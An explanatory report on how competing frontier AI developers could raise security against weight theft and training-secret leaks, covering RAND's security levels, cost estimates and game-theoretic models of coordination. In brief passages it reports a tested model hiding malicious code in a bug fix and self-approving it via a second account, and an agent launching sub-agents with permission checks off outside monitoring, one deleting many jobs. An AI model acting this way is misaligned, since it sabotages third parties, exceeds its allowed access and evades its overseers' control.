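# Unilateral and coordinated investment in AI security: how competing developers could raise security together

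## What is being protected, and how secure are the leading developers now?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. They hold assets that criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to copy and, in some cases, corrupt. AI security here means protecting those assets from unauthorized access. Using AI to find holes in other people's networks is a separate subject, but a related one, because a model that is good at breaking into networks is among the assets most worth stealing.

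A developer can raise its security unilaterally, whatever its rivals do. It can also coordinate with them, so that several developers raise their security together or each does so only if the others do. The difference matters because strong protection is expensive and slows a company down, and because a theft from a less careful rival can undo much of the benefit of one company's protection.

### What an attacker could take or damage

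A trained AI model consists of numbers, usually many billions of them, called model weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the files that hold the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research institute RAND, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft.

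Stolen weights come without most of the owner's safeguards, because much of the safeguarding happens outside the model. A developer runs classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also keeps logs, checks who its customers are and closes accounts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, have identical weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's close reading of the company's report. Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers, while only invited users get Mythos 5. Someone who copied the weights would have the model without any classifiers. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove most of the refusals with a modest amount of further training.

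A model's weights can be stolen even if its developer never releases the model. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. By the summer of 2026, one of these, "Model 2", was heavily used inside the company for coding, agentic work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

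Stealing a model's weights is different from distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, often through ordinary customer access. Distillation copies some of the model's capability without taking the weights, so a developer defends against it by monitoring customers and limiting what the model shows them, rather than by securing its servers.

Training secrets are a second kind of asset. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel to its study of weights, define them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms, roughly a threefold efficiency gain each year. A rival that learned a few years'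 worth of such methods could avoid most of the computing bill.

Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a small number of servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat channels and employees' heads, and an important idea may be short enough to pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes by which know-how can leak. The experts they consulted thought that human routes, such as a careless remark at a conference or a spy who befriends an engineer, were highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, including amateurs. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions.

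An attacker could also sabotage the training process without stealing anything. An attacker who could change training data or code could plant a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets some trigger, and the developer would then distribute the altered model. One way in is through the outside software that every developer depends on. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and with access to the internet. In one run, according to rud.is, the model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve its own change. The target was not an AI developer, but the same method could be used against one.

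An incident at Anthropic suggests that a developer might be slow to notice tampering with its systems. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster that held very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off and outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against. No outsider was involved, but the company learned of the incident from the damage, and a covert change to a training run would cause no visible damage.

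### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of a developer's security use a scale that Nevo and colleagues introduced in the 2024 study. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and grades a developer by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. RAND describes each class of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Strongest attacker the developer could probably stop | Rough size of the operation | Example of a fitting measure |
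|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Prompt software updates |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy openings | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Multi-factor login for all staff |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | A programme to deter and detect theft by employees |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a standard operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | Vetting of staff to government standards |
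| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | An isolated network, with no connection to outside networks, for work with the weights |

The steps between security levels are very uneven. Between SL3 and SL5, the attacker's budget grows a thousandfold, and the attacker gains advantages that money alone does not buy, such as legal cover and access to telecommunications. The defender's task also changes in kind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who applied the scale to training secrets, judge that the lowest two levels amount to ordinary good practice and that a company can reach the third while still operating much like a normal company. The top two would reshape how people work, slow the company down and cost it money, and some of the measures may be impossible without a government's help.

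The scale for training secrets supplements the original scale for model weights. Protecting a training secret at a given level requires adequate protection for the underlying models as well as further measures, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. A developer may reasonably aim for different levels for the two assets. It might want SL4 for its weights but only the second level for its training secrets if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The press usually reports a single grade for a company, which is incomplete because it nearly always covers only the weights.

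Because the grade depends on the attacker, a developer can slip down the scale without changing anything if attackers improve. Attackers can now use AI models to help them break in. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. These participants were invited to look for flaws so that OpenAI could repair them, but uninvited attackers can use the same tools. Measures that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may therefore not be enough for SL3 today.

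### Where the developers stand in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at SL3 or just below it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has looked closely at how the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this is well below what protection against a state like China requires. Rosen thought that getting further would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive material (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger,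 a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies could do much more and should "frankly be required to".

Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to any precise grade, because an outsider can learn a good deal from former employees, job advertisements and published policies but cannot test whether a control works. Reuters could not independently confirm the report.

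However, Anthropic's own concessions make this objection much weaker. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's protections as aimed at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections' scope excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against these threats, and that it is investing heavily to do so.

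Anthropic's security standard used to exclude fewer insiders from the threats it covers. The standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and is separate from SL3 despite the similar name. According to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), the text at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It put the standard into effect that month with the release of Claude Opus 4, as described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025).

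AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, presumes that Anthropic made the change because it had to meet the standard and could not do so under the old wording. This is a guess, though the dates fit. The blog also argues that the exception probably covers many employees, and that an outside attacker who hacks one of them gains that employee's access, so the exception leaves a gap for many outsiders as well. RAND's SL3 includes insiders among the attackers a developer should be able to stop. A company that leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope therefore seems, by its own account, to fall somewhat short of full SL3, which is close to what Rosen said.

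The August report also lists ten substantial controls on access to weights. For example, two people must approve access, computers run only approved software, and a limit on outgoing bandwidth makes it slow to move a very large file out. Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six, so a reader cannot tell how far to rely on any one of them. The company expects protecting the weights to get harder because it keeps adding computing capacity at suppliers whose own security varies, and because attackers are gaining from better models faster than defenders are. As it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation more difficult, stealing the weights also becomes a relatively more attractive way to get a model without safeguards.

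There is less evidence about the other developers. In its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety policy, OpenAI sets a "High" security standard and promises a "Critical" one later. AI Lab Watch, writing before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, found that OpenAI did not specify which attackers the High standard should stop, and thought the standard's themes sounded like SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, explicitly uses RAND's scale in its plans. It recommends security in line with SL2 for some dangerous capabilities, rising to about SL4 for models that can carry on AI research with essentially no human involvement. These recommendations are for future models and don't describe how Google's servers are defended now. Neither Meta nor SpaceXAI appears to have a public grade on RAND's scale, whether from the company itself or from outsiders.

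Industry-wide estimates are similar. Attack Surface AI describes the leading companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4, and warned that none of this is stated publicly. These judgements probably rely on overlapping sources and private conversations, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Nobody in this debate, including the companies, claims that any developer could reliably keep out a determined major state.

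No theft of a leading developer's weights has been publicly confirmed in 2026. The closest incident was in April, when contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to the company's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most closely held model, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the breach, and reports that they did not access any weights or customer data. They could query the model on Anthropic's computers only until Anthropic cancelled the key, whereas with the weights they could have run it themselves indefinitely. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that weights are secure, because the attackers most likely to succeed are intelligence services, which do not announce their successes, and a victim that noticed a theft would have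 reasons to keep quiet.

### Public goods and collective action

If developers, officials and outside critics broadly agree that security is too weak, it may seem odd that the companies do not strengthen it. Economists have terms for such situations.

A public good is something, such as clean air, that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A developer's security is partly a public good. When a model that could help build a biological weapon stays out of criminal hands, everyone is safer, including the developer's competitors and people who never paid it anything. Such effects on others are called spillovers. They can also be harmful, as when a careless developer loses a dangerous model and others suffer the consequences.

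A collective action problem arises when the members of a group would all be better off if everyone contributed to something, but each has reason to hold back because the contributor bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. AI Lab Watch argues that SL5, the highest level of security, is an example because a company that adopted it alone would slow down and become less competitive, and that companies are therefore not planning to do so. The blog adds that a developer cannot readily prove to its rivals how secure it is, so each may suspect the others of cutting corners even when all have promised not to. Google DeepMind comes close to this view in its safety framework, where it warns that its measures will protect society only "if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

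## What does stronger security cost a developer that acts alone?

A collective action problem arises only if the contributor gives up something substantial. A developer that strengthens its security alone spends money and staff time, slows its research, loses current and prospective employees, and makes its products less convenient for customers. It also has to order some buildings and hardware years before it needs them. A shielded building is a one-time expense apart from upkeep, but an approval step delays researchers every time they want to run an experiment. One-time expenses are easier to estimate, but the daily burdens probably matter more to a company in a close race.

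### Money and staff

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI systems. He said the estimate was not well calibrated, and he gave no calculation that others could check. The fraction may well be lower today, because developers' computing bills have grown enormously since then and the cost of vetting staff or rewriting software does not grow in proportion.

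Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, expects full-scale SL5 data centres to require tens of billions of dollars. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the American government own them and run them together with companies. The sum is an upper limit on the extra cost of security, because a developer needs data centres anyway.

Staff are a recurring cost. Anthropic's security team had two part-time members in 2022 and a few dozen people by the time of Ladish's talk, and the company planned to double the team soon. In its 2024 study, RAND recommends two independent layers of protection at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one layer still faces the others. Engineers have to build, test and keep repairing each layer. At SL4, the team must also be able to find previously unknown software flaws itself, which is a rare skill.

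### Slower research

The delay caused by stronger security probably hurts a developer more than the direct expense, as the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. If fewer employees can use a model's weights, fewer can contribute to work that needs them. If a company divides its research secrets among separate teams, fewer people look at each problem. These restrictions slow safety research too, since much of it consists of experiments on the newest model.

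The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) shows how SL5 could affect daily work. It would keep the weights in enclaves, which are small, heavily restricted parts of a larger isolated network. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Each program would first have to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature. At least two authorised people would have to be present in any room with access to the network, and large transfers out of an enclave would travel on encrypted drives. The drafters concede that the rule on transfers might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Researchers could still try out ideas quickly in the larger network around the enclaves, so the delays would fall mainly on work that uses the weights directly, such as training a model or studying its internals.

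Protecting training secrets slows people down in other ways. The fourth level of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scale for protecting such secrets would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside computers and allow remote work only from approved, fixed locations. The fifth would end remote work on the secrets and stop anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive areas. They regard this last restriction as particularly hard for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several fields. The ban on outside assistants would burden a frontier developer less than most companies, because such a developer could run its own model inside the isolated network.

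Good design can reduce the productivity lost to stronger security. Most employees who use a model never need to copy its weights, so Brundage suggests that companies give staff a narrow interface for querying a model or training it further without moving the weights. RAND also recommends such interfaces and thinks they could significantly ease the trade-off between security and productivity. Some of the experts it consulted insisted that the weights could be secure only if no more than a few dozen people had authorised access, while others thought so small a number unnecessary or infeasible.

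### Anthropic's attempt to measure the slowdown

Anthropic has come closest to measuring these delays. In February 2026 it proposed a very small simulation of how its staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and similarly strict physical controls. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its former targets, the first phase was to produce a list of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May.

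On 5 May the company moved this deadline to 30 September. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) explained that it wanted to spend the resources on ordinary hardening across the company for now. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. The postponement suggests that even a large developer cannot easily prepare for state attackers while it is still fixing everyday weaknesses, because both draw on the same resources.

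In October Anthropic reported that it had built the prototype, listed the controls it would need and begun implementing them. Most of the effort had gone into isolated test environments, where it runs workloads to measure how much the isolation reduces productivity. It also plans to move some inference, the running of trained models to answer requests, into isolated environments soon. Inference is easier to isolate than research because requests and answers can pass through a narrow, well-defined channel.

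The public roadmap contains no figure for the lost productivity. A figure from this prototype would probably be too low for full SL5, because Anthropic put little work into the physical controls. A test of software in an isolated network leaves out the time people lose travelling to a guarded room, leaving their phones outside and waiting for a second authorised person.

Without a measurement, the best evidence is expert opinion, which is weakest on how much security slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, half of whom took part in writing. They concluded that security begins to constrain work noticeably at the third level, but they gave no percentage. Most participants were security specialists and only one had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge which controls stop an attacker than how much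 they slow a research team. The participants largely agreed that the strictest measures were costly but necessary against the strongest attackers, and disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost for a particular company.

### Lost hires and less convenient products

A researcher who dislikes new security rules can join a competitor. Brundage thinks a company could not sustain a measure that slowed its work by half or drove its researchers to a rival, although few single measures would have such a large effect. He also thinks it is unworkable to require government security clearances for everyone at the American frontier developers, because they depend on many non-citizens.

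Thiergart and colleagues propose private vetting instead, in five tiers. Employees with the most sensitive access would face interviews, intensive monitoring, and restrictions that continue after they leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would add limits on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and company review of what employees publish. Vetting is largely a one-time step, but employees live with the other rules every day. Nobody appears to have measured how many researchers would leave over these rules. Each departure could also undo some of the security benefit, since a researcher who moves to a rival still remembers training secrets.

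Customers would also notice some of the controls. RAND would cap the number of requests from one account at SL3. At SL5 it would have the model take the same time over every request, so that attackers learn nothing from the timing, but quick answers would then take as long as slow ones. SL5 also puts security ahead of availability. An outage might last longer because engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault. Defences against distillation can also make a product less useful. These drawbacks last as long as the controls are in place, and they are greatest for a developer that acts alone, because its customers can switch to a competitor that doesn't have the controls.

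### Buildings and hardware that take years

A developer cannot reach SL5 quickly, however much it spends. Thiergart and colleagues focus their first draft on measures that have to start years in advance. Rooms with access to the protected network need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, almost no windows, and shielding against radio signals, which builders should include from the start. Chip companies decide on a chip's security features years before they sell it, so a developer that asks for better protection late in the process has to wait for the next design. Vetting programmes take time to set up, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that accrediting secure buildings may also take years.

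The most common estimate for the whole effort is five years, but people differ on what work it covers. SecurityWeek, reporting on RAND's 2024 study, applies it to implementing the necessary measures, including separate isolated networks and hardware that prevents decrypted weights from leaving it. Ladish applies it to only part of the research and development. RAND based its recommendations mainly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, so the number is best read as informed opinion. Five years from 2024 is 2029, roughly matching the draft standard's target of 2028 or 2029. Anthropic, however, thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both estimates are right, the models that most need SL5 will exist a year or two before any developer can reach it.

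A developer can do the one-off work early, by constructing the buildings, ordering the hardware and setting up the vetting, and impose the daily restrictions only when its models become dangerous enough. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Nevo also favours preparing early, because having the tools does not by itself slow AI progress. But a company that does this alone pays for capacity it may never use.

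### What a slowdown does to a lead

Security controls that slow research every day can gradually erase a developer's lead. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and accepts controls that slow its research by 20%. In twelve months it makes 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 months of progress, while the rival makes 12. Its lead shrinks by 2.4 months and, at that rate, is gone after 20 months. Other slowdowns give the following results.

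| Slowdown | Progress in twelve months | Lead lost in a year | Time until a four-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.76 months | 0.24 months | 200 months |
| 10% | 10.8 months | 1.2 months | 40 months |
| 20% | 9.6 months | 2.4 months | 20 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months |

If all rivals accept the same 20% slowdown, each makes 9.6 months of progress in a year, so the industry moves more slowly but the companies stay in the same order. The leader is still ahead by four months of full-speed work.

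The four-month lead is realistic, since Brundage judges that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. The 20% is an assumption, and so is the steady pace of research. If better models speed up later research, an early delay sets the developer back further than the table shows, because it also slows the work that the delayed model would have helped with.

Anthropic used similar reasoning to justify revising its safety policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company argued that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers might take the lead. A company has an obvious interest in making this argument. It is still a strong argument when controls slow a developer by 20%, but a weak one when they slow it by 2%.

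### Does security pay for itself?

If a developer's own gains from stronger security covered the costs, there would be no collective action problem. A developer has good commercial reasons to protect weights and training secrets that were very expensive to produce, and a reputation for security may win it government and business customers.

In the same illustrative example, suppose that a theft would wipe out the whole four-month lead. Controls that delay research by 2.4 months a year are then worth adopting only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by about 60 percentage points (2.4 ÷ 4). Controls that slow research by 2%, or 0.24 months a year, need to cut it by only 6 points. A developer acting on the first motive alone would therefore readily adopt the controls that slow research slightly, but would adopt the more disruptive ones only if it thought theft was likely without them.

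Even this probably overstates the private benefit. A commercial rival in the same country could hardly sell a stolen model openly, and an intelligence service that took one might use it quietly. Brundage points out that the public may never learn of a theft, in which case the company suffers no direct financial or reputational harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a flaw in a model for use in wartime, which would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime.

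Customers give a developer reason to go somewhat further. RAND's levels include standards that the American government already applies to its suppliers. SL3 includes the rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information, and SL4 adds FedRAMP High, the strictest federal standard for unclassified data in cloud services. A developer that wants large government contracts thus has a commercial reason to meet parts of both levels. But FedRAMP High is only one of many SL4 measures, and it applies to the service the customer uses, so the developer can meet it there and leave its research network unchanged. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what Top Secret material gets. A developer might provide that for one government customer's copy of a model without changing how its own researchers work.

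A developer's private incentive to improve security seems to end somewhere above SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that defence contractors and companies in other regulated industries already maintain measures like those of SL3, so a business can evidently afford them. Ladish thought that private incentives might take developers to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, but not to SL5. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly at SL3 or just below it in late 2026, which is consistent with this. However, Anthropic's work on isolated environments suggests that a developer will pay for some measures beyond SL3 on its own.

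## Who gains when one developer becomes more secure?

A developer that goes beyond SL3 gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals and the public also gain when attackers fail. How the developers' efforts combine determines how much the others gain and whether rivals also upgrade. Economists developed most of the theory of how such efforts combine by studying dikes, airlines and burglar alarms.

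### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer questioned the usual assumption that the supply of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike on their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the smallest contribution determines how safe everyone is. He called this the weakest-link case. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough for everybody.

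Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the distinction to computer systems. Each of two people chooses an effort x, which costs c per unit, and receives a value v if the system works. Person 1's payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) × v₁ − c₁x₁

where P is the probability that the system works and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts. If efforts add up, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free-rides, meaning that they enjoy the result without contributing. If the minimum counts, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing person, so the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone. Adding people therefore makes a sum-of-efforts system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort expensive.

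Free riding is nevertheless a smaller problem in the weakest-link case. A citizen who neglects their dike floods their own house along with everyone else's. Varian finds that when the participants are identical, the highest level of effort they would choose separately is also the best level for the group, however many there are. But lower levels are stable too. If all the neighbours have built one-metre dikes, building a two-metre stretch wastes money.

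Hirshleifer expected people to settle at the highest stable level because everyone prefers it, and he kept to this view in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to his original paper. Varian shows that this is the only outcome if people act in turn and can see what those before them did. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments under these conditions. As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest in the weakest-link case and highest in the best-shot case. AI developers are less well placed than these participants because they cannot readily see how secure their rivals are.

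Many real cases lie between the pure ones. Hirshleifer's correction includes a formula for those between the sum and the weakest link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, give each a weight, and add them up:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, the result is the sum of the contributions. If the first weight is 1 and the others are 0, only the smallest contribution counts. If the weights decline gradually, the smallest contribution counts most, but the others still count. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call such goods "weaker-link" and consider them common in international problems.

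### Interdependent security

Hirshleifer and Varian treat protection as shared by the whole group. An organisation that buys security usually wants to protect its own property first, but its safety also depends on others. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied this situation in *Interdependent Security*, using the example of airlines that transfer baggage to one another. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but has no time to screen those transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

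In their two-airline version, p is the chance that an airline without screening loses a plane to a bag it checked in itself, and q is the chance that it loses one to a bag from a rival that does not screen. A bombing costs L, and screening costs c. They assume that a second bomb does no additional damage. If the rival screens its bags, screening reduces an airline's expected loss by pL. If the rival does not, screening reduces it by only pL(1 − q), because the rival's bag would sometimes have destroyed the plane anyway.

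Kunreuther and Heal set p at 0.2, q at 0.1 and L at 1,000. Screening is worth 200 to an airline if its rival screens and 180 if its rival does not. If screening costs 185, each airline wants to screen only if the other does. Both screening and neither screening are therefore Nash equilibria, because in either case neither airline can do better by changing only its own choice. This is an assurance game, although Kunreuther and Heal call it a coordination problem. If screening costs between 200 and 280, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma. Neither will screen even if the other does, but both would be better off if both screened, since each loses 280 on average when neither does.

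The incentive can be weaker still in a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. If the other n − 1 machines in a network of n are unprotected, protecting one machine is worth pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ to its owner. With the same illustrative numbers, the value is 180 for two machines but about 77 for ten, and it approaches zero as the network grows.

AI developers resemble the airlines in that one failure may cause most of the damage. If two developers have equally capable models, a thief who has one model gains little from stealing the other. The comparison is inexact, because AI developers do not normally pass bags or viruses to one another.

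### Two developers and an attacker who tries both

If attackers try every developer, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft is one minus the chance that every attempt fails. Writing pᵢ for the chance that developer i loses its model, and multiplying over all developers:

Chance of at least one theft = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose two developers have equal models. An attempted theft succeeds with probability 0.4 against weak security and 0.1 against strong security. If either model is stolen, each developer loses 100, and a second theft adds no further loss. These numbers are invented for illustration.

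| Developers that have upgraded | Chance of at least one theft | Expected loss to each developer | Saving to each from the latest upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 | 64 | – |
| One | 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46 | 46 | 18 |
| Both | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 | 19 | 27 |

The second upgrade is worth more than the first. Each upgrade cuts the chance of theft from the developer that makes it by 0.3, but this helps only if the rival keeps its own model safe. A weak rival does so 60% of the time, so the upgrade raises the chance that neither model is stolen by 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6). With a strong rival, which keeps its model safe 90% of the time, the gain is 0.27 (0.3 × 0.9). Good security at one developer therefore makes good security at the other more worthwhile, which is the opposite of what happens when efforts add up.

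The two upgrades together save each developer 45. The developers' choices depend on how the cost of an upgrade compares with 18, 27 and 45. If an upgrade costs less than 18, each developer upgrades on its own, and its rival gains 18 for free. The next table shows one developer's total cost (its expected loss plus any payment for an upgrade) at two prices above 18.

| Who upgrades | Total cost if an upgrade costs 22 | Total cost if an upgrade costs 35 |
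|---|---|---|
| Both developers | 19 + 22 = 41 | 19 + 35 = 54 |
| Only this developer | 46 + 22 = 68 | 46 + 35 = 81 |
| Only the rival | 46 | 46 |
| Neither | 64 | 64 |

If upgrading costs 22, a developer does better to upgrade when its rival does (41 against 46, where lower is better) and better to hold back when its rival does not (64 against 68). This is an assurance game, as it is for any upgrade cost from 18 to 27. Both developers would prefer 41 each, but they could be stuck at 64 because neither is sure the other will upgrade. Convincing evidence that its rival is upgrading would be enough to get a developer to upgrade too.

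If an upgrade costs 35, a developer does better not to upgrade, whatever its rival does. Its total cost is 46 instead of 54 if the rival upgrades, and 64 instead of 81 if the rival doesn't. Both developers therefore end up with a cost of 64, although each would have had 54 if both had upgraded. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises when the upgrade costs between 27 and 45. Evidence about the rival does not help at these costs, because a developer that learns its rival has upgraded still saves 8 by not upgrading, when the price is 35. An agreement at this price has to include a penalty for breaking it or a payment for keeping it.

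The two games also differ in what happens after everyone has upgraded. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*, an account of Kunreuther and Heal's work for general readers, says that nobody has an incentive to dismantle protection once everyone has it. This is true in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma each developer would gain by quietly relaxing its controls if they impose an ongoing burden that it can end, as the daily restrictions that come with strong security do.

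If each upgrade costs more than 45, the two developers would not upgrade even if they could sign a binding contract with each other, but the upgrades might still benefit society. Suppose each theft also does 800 of damage to the public, so that the total loss is 1,000. Two upgrades reduce the chance of theft by 0.45 and save an expected 450, which would justify spending up to 225 on each. At any cost between 45 and 225, the upgrades would be worthwhile for society, but an agreement between the developers would not produce them.

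Real developers differ in their costs, which sometimes helps upgrades get started. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extended their analysis to unequal parties and worked out when one party's change leads others to follow. In the two-developer example, suppose an upgrade costs the first developer 15 and the second 25. The first upgrades alone, since 15 is less than 18. The second upgrade is now worth 27, so the second developer follows, although it would never have upgraded first. If the first developer's cost is 20 instead, neither upgrades. Anything that brings this cost below 18 then leads both to upgrade, and afterwards the first developer would keep its upgrade even at the full cost of 20.

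More developers make the problem harder. With five equal developers, all weak, the chance of at least one theft is about 0.92. One upgrade then saves each developer only 3.9, because one of the other four will probably lose its model anyway. The last of five upgrades saves each developer 19.7, and all five together save each 51.3. Developers acting alone would therefore upgrade only at a cost below 3.9, and the prisoner's dilemma would cover upgrade costs from 19.7 to 51.3, a much wider range than for two developers. One weak developer among four strong ones also raises the chance of a theft considerably, from 0.41 if all five are strong to 0.61.

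### When the attacker goes for the weakest target

Now suppose the attacker makes only one attempt and chooses the less secure of the two developers. If both are weak, the chance of a theft is 0.40. If one upgrades, the attacker goes to the other, and the chance is still 0.40. It falls to 0.10 only when both have upgraded. The first upgrade doesn't reduce the shared risk because it diverts the attack to the rival, an effect known as displacement.

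If a theft from either developer costs each of them 100, the first upgrade is worth nothing to either and the second is worth 30 to each. They face the same problem as the islanders with their dikes. Both would like to upgrade together at any cost below 30 each, but neither would upgrade alone, even at a cost of 1. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that stays weak keeps the risk at 0.40 for itself as well. Two developers that could see each other's security would have little trouble agreeing to upgrade together.

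The incentives change if the victim bears the loss alone. Suppose a theft costs the victim 100 and the rival nothing, and that an attacker facing two equally secure developers picks one at random. When both are weak, each has an expected loss of 20. A developer that upgrades alone cuts its own expected loss to zero and doubles its rival's to 40. The rival then has a strong reason to catch up, because upgrading would reduce its expected loss from 40 to 5. If an upgrade costs 18, each developer is better off upgrading whatever the other does. Each then bears a total of 23, made up of 18 for the upgrade and 5 in expected loss, compared with 20 if neither had upgraded. They have spent too much, at least from their own point of view, because each was partly paying to divert the attacker to the other.

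Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, analyses the same tension for a large number of identical households. A precaution can reduce what a burglar takes once inside and, if burglars can see it, divert them to another house. When all households take the same precaution, none of them diverts burglars to another, but burglary becomes less profitable and therefore less common. A household acting alone ignores this deterrent effect because its own contribution to it is negligible. Shavell concludes that, compared with what they would choose as a group, households always spend too little on precautions that burglars cannot see. They may spend too little or too much on visible ones, depending on whether deterrence or diversion is the larger effect.

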